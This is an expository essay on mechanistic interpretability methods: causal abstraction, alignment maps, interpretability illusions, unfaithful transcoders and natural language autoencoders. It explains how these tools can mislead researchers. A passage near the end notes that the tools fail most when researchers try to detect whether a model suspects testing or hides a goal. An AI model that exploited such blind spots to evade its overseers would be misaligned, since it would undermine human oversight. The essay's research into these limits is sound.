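Suppose a network receives four inputs, each 0 or 1, and must compute whether $(x_1 = x_2) = (x_3 = x_4)$. The answer is true if both pairs match or if neither does. A natural algorithm first computes $B_1$, whether the first pair matches, and $B_2$, whether the second pair matches. It then checks whether $B_1 = B_2$.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a small network that follows this algorithm. In a simplified version, the first layer has four neurons:

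$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\quad \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1),\quad \mathrm{ReLU}(x_3-x_4),\quad \mathrm{ReLU}(x_4-x_3).$$

If $x_1 = x_2$, the first two neurons are both 0, and otherwise one of them is 1. The last two neurons do the same for the second pair of inputs. Later layers add up each pair of neurons and output "true" if the two sums are equal. We might therefore propose that the first two neurons hold $B_1$ and the last two hold $B_2$.

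To test this, we take a base input, (1, 1, 0, 1), and a source input, (1, 0, 1, 0). The base input gives the activations (0, 0, 0, 1) and the answer "false", because only its first pair matches. The source input gives the activations (1, 0, 1, 0). If we copy the first two activations from the source into the base run, we get (1, 0, 0, 1). Both sums are now 1, so the network answers "true". The algorithm also gives "true", because setting $B_1$ to false makes it equal to $B_2$.

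If we had wrongly proposed that the last two neurons hold $B_1$, the same swap would have given (0, 0, 1, 0) and the answer "false", which the algorithm doesn't predict. But with (1, 0, 0, 0) as the source, the swap gives the predicted answer even under the wrong proposal. One successful swap is therefore weak evidence, so researchers average the results of many swaps.

In general, let $h_b$ and $h_s$ be a layer's activations on the base and source inputs. An alignment map $\phi$ is a one-to-one function that rewrites activations as new coordinates. The researcher assigns separate coordinates to each variable and may leave some unused. To swap a variable $V$, we compute

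$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(\phi(h_b)\ \text{with the coordinates for } V \text{ taken from } \phi(h_s)\big)$$

and let the network continue from $h'$. Interchange intervention accuracy over $n$ pairs of inputs is

$$\mathrm{IIA}(\phi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[N(h'_i) = A(b_i,\, V \leftarrow V(s_i))\big],$$

where $N(h'_i)$ is the network's answer after the swap and $A(b_i, V \leftarrow V(s_i))$ is the algorithm's answer on the base input when $V$ has the value it would have on the source input. The bracket counts 1 if they agree and 0 if they don't. In the form that researchers usually test, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if some allowed $\phi$ gives perfect agreement for every pair of inputs and every combination of variables. In our example, $\phi$ leaves the activations as they are. The right proposal has an IIA of 100 per cent, and the wrong one has 50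 per cent on random inputs.

Trained networks rarely hold each variable in its own group of neurons. When Geiger and others trained a network on a version of this task, they found no groups of neurons that held $B_1$ and $B_2$, but they found both variables after rotating the layer's coordinates. Researchers usually look for such a rotation with distributed alignment search, which keeps the network fixed and trains $\phi$ until the swaps have the predicted results. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) uses this method and takes a high IIA to mean that the network faithfully implements the hypothesis. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, however, treats a successful alignment as necessary but not sufficient.

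### How a map can do the algorithm's work

Geiger and colleagues also describe a circuit that shows why caution is needed. It computes the answer, $d_2$, from all four inputs in a single step. It also computes $d_1$, which records whether the first pair matches, but never uses it. Few people would say that this circuit compares $B_1$ with $B_2$.

But we can choose a map that sets $B_1 = d_1$ and defines $B_2$ as whether $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the same. $B_2$ is then true exactly when the second pair matches. On the base input (1, 1, 0, 1), $d_1$ is true and $d_2$ is false, so $B_1$ is true and $B_2$ is false. Now we swap in a false $B_1$ and keep $B_2$ false. Under the map, $d_1$ is now false and must differ from $d_2$, so $d_2$ becomes true. The circuit outputs "true", as does the algorithm, and the same holds for every other pair of inputs.

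The swap succeeded because the map itself compared $B_1$ with $B_2$ and changed the circuit's answer directly. No linear map could do this here, since the same change in $B_1$ has to raise $d_2$ on some inputs and lower it on others.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that an unrestricted map can match any algorithm to any network under five assumptions:

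- The possible inputs are countable, which means that we could number them. This is true of texts and of digital images.
- Every layer keeps the inputs distinct, so that no two inputs give the same activations.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some activations that would lead the network to give it.
- The network is large enough. Each variable can have its own neuron, in the right order of computation, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
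- The network gives the right answers on the task.

Most of these assumptions are mild. For example, Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights almost certainly keeps its inputs distinct, if we ignore rounding.

The idea of the proof is to build a map that works like a lookup table:

1. Number the inputs. Since each input gives different activations, a map can write the input's number into every coordinate. On input 14, for example, the coordinates might read 14, 14, 14.
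2. Assign one coordinate to each variable. The coordinate identifies the input, so we can look up what value the variable should have.
3. Swap a coordinate from input 10 into the run on input 14, which gives 10, 14, 14. No ordinary run produces this mixture, so we can decide which activations it stands for.
4. Work out the algorithm's answer for this swap, and let the mixture stand for activations from which the network gives that answer.

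The third assumption guarantees that suitable activations exist. There are infinitely many, so each mixture can have its own and the map remains one-to-one. The network provides only distinct activations and the ability to produce each answer, while we carry out the algorithm's steps ourselves when we construct the map.

If any map is allowed, every algorithm for the task is a valid description of the network under some map, including quicksort for a network that runs mergesort. A perfect IIA would then give no reason to prefer one algorithm, as a realist would, or to keep both, as a pluralist would. Restricting the maps doesn't guarantee a unique answer, since Méloux and colleagues found many perfect mappings in XOR networks even when the maps could use only groups of neurons.

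### What flexible maps found in practice

The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that it can be learned from a limited number of examples. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained three kinds of map on small networks for the pair-matching task, with lists of four numbers in place of single digits. The simplest map only selected neurons. The second was linear, a rotation with or without a reflection. The third was nonlinear, a reversible neural network of adjustable size.

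Choosing neurons generally worked worst. With linear maps, the algorithm that computes both $B_1$ and $B_2$ matched the early layers much better than the third. This seemed to show where the network held these variables. With nonlinear maps, however, the IIA was nearly perfect in every layer. The most complex maps reached an IIA of over 80 per cent on an untrained network with random weights.

The exception was an algorithm that copies $x_1$ and does everything else in a single step. Its IIA stayed near 50 per cent with all three kinds of map. When Sutter and colleagues used only 1,000 training examples, the nonlinear map passed 99 per cent on those examples, but with 1.28 million it stayed below about 55 per cent, apparently because it could memorise the smaller set but not the larger one.

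They also tested language models from the Pythia family on the IOI task. Their algorithm has a single variable, which records the order of the names. If the order is Mary, John, John, the algorithm answers with the first name. Only the two larger models, with 160 and 410 million weights, learned the task. Nonlinear maps still aligned the algorithm with models of all four sizes, and the alignment was perfect when the weights were random. For the two smallest models, the fit was somewhat worse after training than before.

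The size of the map needed was more informative. The largest model began to do the task after about 3,000 training steps. A nonlinear map with eight layers achieved near-perfect IIA at every stage, including before training. Maps with one or two layers succeeded only later. Linear maps achieved near-perfect IIA only on the fully trained model, and their IIA rose roughly as the model's own performance did.

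A plausible explanation is that an untrained model's activations identify the words in the prompt, but the model does not compute the order of the names, so the map has to. Once the model computes the order itself, a simple map is enough. On this reading, the complexity of the map measures how much of the algorithm the network does not compute. Sutter and colleagues find this intuition appealing but say they can't justify it formally. They also note that IIA with linear maps was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy, so even a linear map may learn part of the task.

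Another experiment used networks whose algorithm was known. The task was to compute

$$(P \text{ and } Q) \text{ or } (Q \text{ and } R),$$

where $P$, $Q$ and $R$ each say whether a pair of inputs matches. This is logically the same as $Q$ and ($P$ or $R$), but the intermediate steps differ. Sutter and colleagues trained some networks to hold the steps of the first formula in their second layer and others to hold those of the second formula. At that layer, linear maps gave a perfect IIA for the right formula and only about 75 or 65 per cent for the wrong one. With nonlinear maps, both formulas scored almost perfectly on both kinds of network.

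This is good evidence that limiting the map can separate rival algorithms. But Sutter and colleagues had trained each step into a fixed group of neurons, which made it easy for a linear map to find. The experiment doesn't show how well linear maps would work on a network that arranges its variables less conveniently.

### Rocks, walls and networks

Philosophers had a similar debate about computation decades earlier. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton, a simple machine that moves through a series of states. Suppose the machine goes through states A, B and A. A rock is in a slightly different physical condition each minute, so we can label its first condition A, its second B and its third A. John Searle argued in 1992 that the molecules in a wall move in some pattern with the same structure as a word-processing program. If they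 were right, saying that a brain or a computer runs a certain program would tell us almost nothing about it.

David Chalmers replied that implementing a computation takes more than passing through a matching series of states. The system would also have to go through the right states if it started differently or received other inputs. Chalmers also required each part of a computational state to correspond to a separate part of the system. Labelling a rock's physical states after the fact doesn't meet these requirements.

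Causal abstraction makes both demands precise, since interventions test what would have happened if the network's state had been different, and each variable has its own coordinates. Geiger and colleagues see the theorem of Sutter and colleagues as a stronger version of the old argument because the usual reply doesn't refute it. The theorem is narrower in that it requires the algorithm to give the same answers as the network, so it wouldn't let us find a word processor in a network that adds numbers.

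Geiger and colleagues accept that the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, because anyone who has the map can control the network as if it contained $B_1$ and $B_2$. But they deny that every such implementation explains the network's behaviour. We usually want an explanation to let us predict what a system will do on inputs nobody has tried, and a lookup table for known inputs can't do that.

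They also find it reassuring that even multi-layered reversible networks failed to learn the maps, but this failure occurred only for the algorithm that copies $x_1$. For the other algorithms, maps of this kind were easy enough to learn that they worked on networks with random weights.

### Linear maps only?

The most common limit is to allow only linear maps. One argument for this is that each layer begins by taking weighted sums of its inputs, so the next layer can extract a variable in a single step if the variable lies along a direction. On this argument, a linear map can add little computation that the network hasn't already done.

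Linear maps can fail the test, so passing it is informative. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports a search for a variable that records whether a model carries a 1 when it adds four-digit numbers. Swapping the best candidate gave the predicted answer on only 1.6 per cent of new problems in one version of the model and 12.5 per cent in another.

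A failure like this doesn't prove that the model lacks the variable, because networks can store variables in other ways. Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence of symbols. These networks use a direction to record which symbol occurred and the size of the activation to record its position. Several symbols can therefore share a line through the activations, and no linear map separates them. Geiger and colleagues knew of no variable stored nonlinearly in a pretrained large language model.

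Linear maps can also succeed when they shouldn't. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, called this an "interpretability illusion". Suppose activations vary with a feature along one direction that has no effect on the output. A second direction could change the output but is normally dormant, meaning it doesn't vary with the input. If a researcher swaps activations along a direction halfway between the two, the difference along the first direction also changes the activation along the second. The output then changes as if the network had used the feature, though it normally never uses this route.

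Makelov and colleagues concluded that researchers who swap directions need further evidence that a direction is the right one, not that they should stop swapping directions. Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues argued in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) that an intervention isn't misleading just because it partly uses directions that the output ignores. For example, a network might write a feature equally along two directions while the next layer reads only one of them. The direction that best describes how the network stores the feature would then include a component that the next layer ignores.

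*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reopened the question with a broader kind of illusion. It needs one direction that separates the inputs and another that controls the output, with no causal connection between them in the network's normal operation. It doesn't need a dormant or ignored direction.

Suppose a layer records the gender of a sentence's subject as −1 for masculine and 1 for feminine, but the model doesn't use this value to choose a verb. It uses a second value, writing "is" if that value is negative and "are" if it is positive. All the subjects are singular, so "the man" gives (−1, −1) and "the woman" gives (1, −1). A linear map can link the two values so that copying the gender from "the woman" into "the man" adds 2 to both values and gives (1, 1). The model then writes "are", as if it followed a rule that women take plural verbs. In this example, rotating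 the values and then swapping one coordinate could raise the second value only to 0, the boundary between "is" and "are". Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that rotations can also produce such features, but under stricter conditions.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues found a map for this absurd rule in the language model Pythia-1b. Nobody would believe that explanation, so it does no harm, but researchers had taken their second example seriously. In that example, the model carries a 1 in two-digit addition, which would give a third account of how language models add, alongside the Clock and the heuristics. Rotations had failed to find the carry variable in Llama 3.1 8B, but Sutter, Yao and colleagues found it with a slightly more flexible map, a rotation followed by a linear map on just two coordinates.

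They then removed those two dimensions from the model's activations. Its accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, so it hardly needed them. They could also use the same difference between inputs to change the answer by amounts other than 10, which suggests that the map had created the link to carrying. Other components may have compensated for the removal, so the result is strong evidence rather than proof. It also doesn't rule out a carry step elsewhere in the model.

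Another warning sign is that the direction separating the inputs is perpendicular to the one that changes the output, as it was in both false cases. When the same kind of map found a real connection, between a singular or plural subject and its verb, the two directions lined up. But Sutter, Yao and colleagues have no general definition of when two directions are causally unrelated. They offer conditions that should usually be sufficient, such as the directions representing unrelated concepts, and a researcher still has to judge whether these hold.

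### A price on complexity

We could instead allow any map but penalise complexity. This is an old idea in interpretability. Researchers worried that a powerful probe would work out a property itself instead of reading it from the network's activations, so they proposed controls for memorisation, plots of accuracy against complexity, and measures of how briefly the probe could be described. According to Sutter and colleagues, these researchers never settled the matter.

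If one algorithm reaches an IIA of 90 per cent with a linear map and another reaches 99 per cent with a two-layer nonlinear map, which explanation is better depends on how much added accuracy justifies an extra layer. The definition of causal abstraction does not specify this amount. Dennett's trade-off between short descriptions and accurate ones raises the same problem.

Researchers don't need to decide how heavily to penalize complexity when one algorithm does at least as well as the others at every level of complexity and clearly better at some. This was true for the networks trained on known formulas, at least at the layer that held the steps. Reporting IIA for maps of varying complexity would show whether one algorithm has this advantage. If the algorithms' IIA curves cross, their ranking depends on the penalty, and the researcher should say so.

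### Testing the map on new inputs

Geiger and colleagues would judge a map by whether it helps us predict behaviour on new inputs. A child who has learned to compare pairs of shapes and faces by the algorithm with $B_1$ and $B_2$ should also be able to compare pairs of arrows. If the child fails, we misidentified what the child learned. Similarly, a variable in a language model that represents "these two match" should also have the right value for kinds of objects other than those used to find it.

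A map's IIA can depend on how much the test inputs differ from the training inputs. The 80 per cent IIA on the untrained network came from inputs that were new to the map but of the same kind as those it was trained on. In the first IOI experiments, the test sentences were new but could contain names from the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues tested with entirely different names, even complex maps failed on the untrained Pythia model. On the trained model, the nonlinear map still gave a perfect IIA and the linear map a reasonably high one. The map for the untrained model had probably learned about particular names, whereas the trained model processed new names in the same way as old ones.

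This test therefore detected a false alignment while still allowing nonlinear maps. It is less likely to detect the false carry variable. If one direction separates sums that need a carry from those that don't, and another reliably changes the tens digit, a map that links them may also work on new sums. Removing the two dimensions revealed the problem because it tested whether the model used them.

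An average IIA may also not show where an alignment fails. A score of 80 per cent could come from scattered errors, or from an algorithm that fits the network perfectly on one kind of input and badly on another. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) separates these cases by linking two inputs whenever swaps between them work in both directions, then looking for groups in which nearly all the inputs are linked to each other. A researcher can then limit the claim that the algorithm fits the network to the inputs in such a group.

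### What would justify a limit

A researcher can't justify a limit by the IIA it produces, because looser limits always allow scores at least as high. The justification has to come from how the network stores and uses information. Linear maps are a sensible first choice because layers start by taking weighted sums, but this doesn't show that every variable lies along a direction.

Evidence from later layers could justify a more flexible map. In the recurrent networks that store position in the size of an activation, a researcher might show that later steps respond differently to large and small activations along the same direction. A map that reads size would then describe something the network itself does. A ten-layer map with the same IIA would need similar evidence for each of its operations.

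It also matters which activations a swap produces. The theorem's construction sends every new mixture of coordinates to activations that the network doesn't produce on any input. This construction is harder to use if swaps must produce activations close to ones that occur naturally. That restriction wouldn't exclude all false alignments, because the direction that controls the output in a parasite feature can be active in normal operation.

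Geiger and colleagues expect the right limits to differ between kinds of system and between tasks, but the choice of limits needn't be arbitrary. Two researchers who propose different algorithms for the same layer of a network can agree on the permitted maps before either trains one, and then test both algorithms on the same new kinds of input.

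## Explanations that predict the output by a different mechanism

A flexible alignment map can itself perform the computation that an algorithm describes, and a component that replaces part of a network can mislead in a similar way. If a transcoder predicts a layer's output by a different mechanism from the layer's own, its latents misdescribe how the layer works, and a low prediction error does not rule this out. Confirming that this has happened requires knowing the layer's real mechanism, so the clearest evidence comes from small networks that researchers built themselves.

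### A latent that memorises one input

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note from Anthropic, starts with a layer that computes the absolute value of each input:

$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

If $x_i = -0.4$, the first term is 0 and the second is 0.4. Each output depends on only one input. In the training data, most inputs are 0 and the rest lie between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on these data found almost exactly the right latents, one for positive values of each input and one for negative values.

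Olah then made 5 per cent of the data copies of a single point, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots)$. The layer handles $p$ like any other input, but the transcoder acquired a latent that recognises $p$ as a whole and outputs $p$:

$$p \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\lambda(x_1 + x_2 + x_3) - b\big).$$

For example, with $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$, the latent's strength is 1 at $p$ and 0 whenever the first three inputs add up to 2 or less. The latents for those three inputs shifted so that they stayed inactive on $p$.

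The transcoder memorised $p$ because training penalises active latents. The layer's own method needs three active latents to produce $p$, while the memorising latent produces it alone. How much this reduces the total penalty depends on how often $p$ occurs and how heavy the penalty is, and Olah found that the product of the two controlled whether such a latent formed. If the layer itself had memorised $p$, this latent would be correct. Large models probably memorise some of their data, so a researcher who found such a latent in a real transcoder couldn't tell by looking at it alone whether the model or the transcoder had done the memorising.

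At $p$ itself, the layer and the transcoder agree. Now lower $x_1$ from 1 to 0.9. The first three outputs of the layer become (0.9, 1, 1). The memorising latent drops to a strength of 0.9, so if the other latents stay inactive, the transcoder gives (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). The Jacobian, the table of how fast each output changes with each input, shows the difference. For the first three inputs and outputs at $p$, the layer's Jacobian is on the left and the transcoder's on the right:

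$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix} \qquad \begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

In the transcoder, the first output is high partly because the second and third inputs are high, but in the layer those inputs have no effect on the first output.

Olah therefore added a second penalty to the training, equal to the sum of the squared differences between the two tables. In our example six entries differ by 1, so the penalty is 6. Computing the full tables for a large layer would take a lot of computation, but comparing how the layer and the transcoder respond to small steps in random directions gives the same result on average. With this "Jacobian matching", the memorising latent disappeared, although the latents for the three inputs remained slightly off.

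A transcoder could still match the Jacobian without using the model's mechanism. A latent with large weights and a very negative bias can supply a steep slope while barely active, so it can correct the Jacobian while adding little to the sparsity penalty. Olah reduced this risk with a penalty that is closer to counting the active latents than to summing their activations.

### How close a match to ask for

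Matching the layer's Jacobian perfectly may not be desirable if the layer uses superposition. Suppose a feature is spread over ten neurons that also help to represent other features. When the feature is present, all ten neurons are active, so the layer responds strongly to changes in that feature and weakly to changes in nine other directions, which correspond to the other features. Olah calls this a blur in the Jacobian and sees no reason to model it. A transcoder that had to reproduce it would need extra latents to represent these side effects.

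Shabalin and Piotrowski measured a Jacobian similarity of about 0.3 in a transcoder for Gemma 3 4B, where 1 would be a perfect match. Blur could explain part of the gap, but probably not most of it. If the layer had one sensitivity of size 10 and nine of size 1, a transcoder that captured only the large one would still score $10/\sqrt{109}$, or 0.96. A transcoder that captured everything except the blur would score 0.3 only if the blur made up 91 per cent of the total squared sensitivity. So either the blur is much larger than in Olah's picture, or the transcoder misses much of what the layer does.

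Shabalin and Piotrowski also looked for false latents in a real model. Earlier work had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B largely to 28 neurons in one layer. In a published transcoder for that layer, 87 latents write to the same part of the layer's output as those neurons. Sixty-three of them closely resemble individual neurons, and removing their contributions cut the model's accuracy on addition from 94.3 to 75.2 per cent. Removing only the other 24 had no noticeable effect, so Shabalin and Piotrowski regard them as artefacts of incomplete training. But removing all 87 cut accuracy to 30.6 per cent, which suggests that the 24 do matter once the other 63 are gone.

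### Wrong or merely clumsy

Olah sorts complaints about sparse autoencoders and transcoders into failures of faithfulness, where the transcoder does not capture the model's real mechanism, and failures of simplicity, where it captures the mechanism in a needlessly complicated way. For example, using many latents that each cover a short stretch of the loop of weekdays makes the mechanism harder to understand, but what the researcher learns is still true. A researcher who relied on the latent that memorised $p$ would learn something false. Olah therefore worries more about faithfulness, but allows that both are matters of degree.

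Olah thinks sparse autoencoders are fairly safe from failures of faithfulness. They describe what a layer's activations contain, not how the layer computed them. A transcoder replaces the layer's computation, so it can predict the layer's output by a different mechanism.

Transcoders can still find a layer's components better than sparse autoencoders do. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) compares the two methods on a model designed so that each MLP's output is a sum of a few known vectors. The transcoder's latents had an average cosine similarity to the true vectors about 50 per cent higher than the sparse autoencoder's.

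There is also a limit to how much a transcoder's mechanism can differ from the network's, because the transcoder has to give the right result after every layer. Olah compares this to requiring two sorting programs to have the same memory contents after every step, which would probably make them the same program. The absolute-value example shows that a transcoder can still compute a single step differently. Its mechanism can differ much more if its latents can skip steps.

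### Two steps turned into one

In a cross-layer transcoder, a latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the predicted output of that layer's MLP and every later one. Researchers at Anthropic used one to find the "Texas" step in the Dallas example. Cross-layer transcoders are attractive mainly because they shorten circuits. Models often strengthen the same feature over several layers, and one latent can represent the whole chain. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found that the average path from the prompt to the answer had 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer.

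They also warned that the shorter, cross-layer circuit has a different causal structure from the model. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer transcoders showed Copenhagen latents activating a Denmark latent, after which the Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforced each other. The cross-layer circuit could not show this mutual reinforcement. If it also happens in the model, the cross-layer circuit is unfaithful.

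Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, tested the worry on a network whose weights they set by hand. It computes ($a$ XOR $b$) AND ($c$ XOR $d$), with 1 for true and −1 for false in the inputs. The first layer has four neurons:

$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1).$$

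One of $e$ and $f$ is 1 if $a$ and $b$ differ, and $g$ and $h$ do the same for $c$ and $d$. The second layer has a single neuron that checks whether both pairs differ:

$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1).$$

When $a = 1$, $b = -1$, $c = -1$ and $d = 1$, the first layer gives $e = \mathrm{ReLU}(1+1-1) = 1$ and $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(1+1-1) = 1$, while $f$ and $g$ are both $\mathrm{ReLU}(-3) = 0$. The second layer gives $i = \mathrm{ReLU}(2-1) = 1$, so the expression is true. If we change $c$ to 1, $c$ and $d$ match, so $h$ and $i$ both become 0.

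Lange and colleagues trained both kinds of transcoder on all 16 possible inputs, and both predicted the outputs of the two layers perfectly. The per-layer transcoders kept the two steps. With enough pressure towards sparsity, the cross-layer transcoder never activated a second-layer latent and used eight first-layer latents as a lookup table. Four of them corresponded to the four inputs for which the expression is true, and wrote the intermediate values and the final answer at the same time. The other four each detected that one of the pairs matched, and cancelled the values that would otherwise be wrong.

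A simplified latent shows how one step can be enough. The value of

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-c+d-3)$$

is 1 for our input and 0 for the other fifteen. Four latents like this, one for each true case, give the right answer on every input without computing either XOR.

An ablation exposes the shortcut. If we remove the second-layer neuron, nothing else in the network writes the answer, yet the transcoder's circuit has no active latent in that layer. This isn't conclusive, because a cross-layer latent may legitimately represent computation that several layers share. Breaking the connection between the layers is a stronger test. In our example, we can leave the inputs alone and set $h$ to 0 after the first layer. The network then computes $i = \mathrm{ReLU}(1-1) = 0$, but the transcoder still predicts 1 because its latents read only $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$. If the second layer had only been strengthening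 an answer that the first had already found, the answer should have survived.

Training favours the shortcut because the usual sparsity penalty is smaller for one latent that writes to several layers than for several latents that each write to one. The penalty joins a latent's output vectors for all layers into one vector and penalises its length. If a latent writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers, the joined vector has length $\sqrt{4} = 2$, whereas four separate latents that each write one of these vectors have a combined length of 4. Transcoders that simply limit the number of active latents don't penalise the extra outputs at all. Lange and colleagues suggest penalising each layer's output separately, but a commenter who tried this on Qwen 3 models saw little change in how the active latents were distributed over the layers.

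### Do real language models show the same thing?

Nobody fully knows the circuit of a real language model, so the evidence from these models is indirect. Lange and colleagues reasoned that if cross-layer transcoders turn deep computations into shallow ones, they should use many latents in early layers and few in late ones. In GPT-2 small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers. When they trained per-layer transcoders with an otherwise matching setup, the number of active latents was similar in every layer.

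The pattern differs in a larger model. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained cross-layer transcoders on Qwen3-8B that could distribute 360 active latents freely over 36 layers. The middle layers, which are the hardest to predict, received the most, with a peak of 14.4 in layer 16. But layer 3 received 13.8, more than its difficulty would suggest, and the last layer received only 0.9. Zhuo and colleagues give the same explanation as Lange and colleagues, that early latents can write to later layers with little extra penalty. So the bias towards early latents seems real, but it doesn't always make the first layer dominate.

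Zhuo and colleagues also report that their method gives more complete circuits. They score completeness by how much of the influence on an answer passes through latents rather than through the transcoder's errors. The lookup table for the XOR network makes no errors, so it would get a perfect score.

In Gemma 2 2B, Lange and colleagues compared circuits from existing cross-layer and per-layer transcoders on several dozen prompts. Nearly all the contribution to the answer came from the first two layers in the cross-layer circuits, whereas it built up steadily through the model in the per-layer circuits. The two kinds of circuit also gave different explanations of how the model predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" in the MIT software licence. The cross-layer circuit looked like pure memorisation, while the per-layer circuit combined latents for forms of "sell" with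 latents for lists of present-tense verbs, which suggested that the model was also using general grammar.

The verb-list latents were active on 11 of 20 new prompts that contained such lists and on none of 20 controls. When the researchers pushed the activations against these latents, Gemma wrote "selling" instead of "sell", and the same intervention changed the verbs in an invented licence that the model can't have memorised. This is good evidence that Gemma has a direction that affects verb form, but weaker evidence that Gemma normally uses it to complete the MIT licence, because the push may work through a normally dormant route, as in an interpretability illusion. As Lange and colleagues acknowledge, the model may have memorised the passage, in which case the cross-layer circuit is right and the intermediate steps are artefacts of the per-layer transcoders.

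Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that, in two cross-layer transcoders, latents that wrote more to later layers tended to be less like any neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. They call this result preliminary, and a latent can describe several neurons accurately without resembling any one of them.

A more direct check is to disturb the model and its substitute in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues did this with a cross-layer transcoder that they had corrected to match the model exactly on the prompt being studied. One layer after the disturbance, the changes in the two had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over later layers. So even a substitute that matched the model's output on a prompt was only a rough guide to how the model would respond to changes in its activations. Short stretches of such a circuit are therefore more trustworthy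 than long chains. Researchers also confirmed the Texas step by intervening on the original model, so that finding doesn't depend on the transcoder alone.

### Descriptions that identify an activation

Natural language autoencoders are the systems mentioned earlier that turn an activation $h$ into an English description $z$ and back again. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, call the copy of the language model that writes the description the verbaliser and the copy that reads it the reconstructor. Training minimises the average of

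$$\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z) \rVert^2,$$

where $\mathrm{AR}(z)$ is the reconstructor's output. For three Claude models, the reconstructions captured 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the activations.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that this objective does not require the text to be readable, or to mean anything related to the activation. The text is readable because they first train both copies on summaries written by Claude, then penalise the verbaliser for drifting from that style.

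Šekrst and Geld illustrate what this leaves untested with an invented description of a state. According to the description, the state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and is the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first part, which identifies the activation. The second part is a claim about what the activation does. If we changed that claim to "the model is estimating the reader's social class", the score would change only as much as the new words moved the reconstructed vector, whether or not the claim was true.

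*How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) shows that a reconstruction can be good even when the explanation behind it contains little truth. The experimenters trained two autoencoders on the model Qwen2.5-7B. One started from Claude's normal summaries and the other from summaries that Claude had deliberately filled with falsehoods. By the end of training, the first captured 70 per cent of the variation and the second 68 per cent. A judge model rated only 0.7 per cent of the second autoencoder's claims about the text as plausible. For the first, that share fell from 21 to 7.6 per cent during training.

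The false descriptions still contained useful information, since they nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly. An autoencoder that started from only the final paragraph of each summary, which described the text's ending, captured 67 per cent of the variation. These results came from one small model with a fairly small training set. Anthropic's system for Claude Opus 4.6 is much more accurate, with 64 per cent of its claims about general themes judged plausible, but its reconstructions captured only 61 per cent of the variation, so the more accurate system had the lower reconstruction score. The judge also checked only claims about the text, which anyone can compare with the text itself, and not claims about what the model is doing with an activation, which are harder to check.

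Fraser-Taliente and colleagues know this, and treat the descriptions as hypotheses to test in other ways. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, and the description suggested that it planned to end on "rabbit". They changed the description to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activations. The model then ended the line with a mouse-related rhyme about half the time, which shows that the activations influence the rhyme.

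Šekrst and Geld accept such results but think they support a narrower conclusion than the descriptions suggest. In another test, replacing "rewarded" with "penalised" in a description changed which answers the model chose. The activation might contain a belief about rewards, a copy of the instructions, or a tendency towards certain answers, and the edit could have the same effect in all three cases. The problem is worst when researchers want to know whether a model suspects it is being tested or has a hidden goal, because they have no independent record of what the model "believes".

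### Does the mechanism matter if every prediction is right?

Readers of the cross-layer study disagreed about whether the lookup table was a failure. One commenter wanted to see an input on which the transcoder and the network gave different answers, because they thought faithfulness is about generalising to unfamiliar inputs. Such an input is easy to find for the simplified lookup table. If $a = 2$, $b = -1$ and $c = d = 1$, then $e = 2$, the other first-layer neurons are 0, and the network outputs $i = 1$. But all four latents in the table are 0, so the table outputs 0.

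Lange agreed that a faithful substitute should do well on new inputs, but argued that faithfulness requires more. Two networks could give the same answers by different methods, as quicksort and mergesort do. For example, one could multiply numbers by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. When another commenter suggested that a single step could do the whole task faithfully, Lange replied that the real circuit has two steps, and that a transcoder is supposed to show how the model solved the task.

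The first commenter didn't dispute the definition, but cared about unfaithfulness only where it leads to wrong predictions about unfamiliar inputs. This is close to the pragmatic view, and it is reasonable, since people study a model's mechanism largely because they can't test the model on every input it will receive. If two explanations gave the same predictions for every possible input, choosing the wrong one would never lead anyone to mispredict the model's output.

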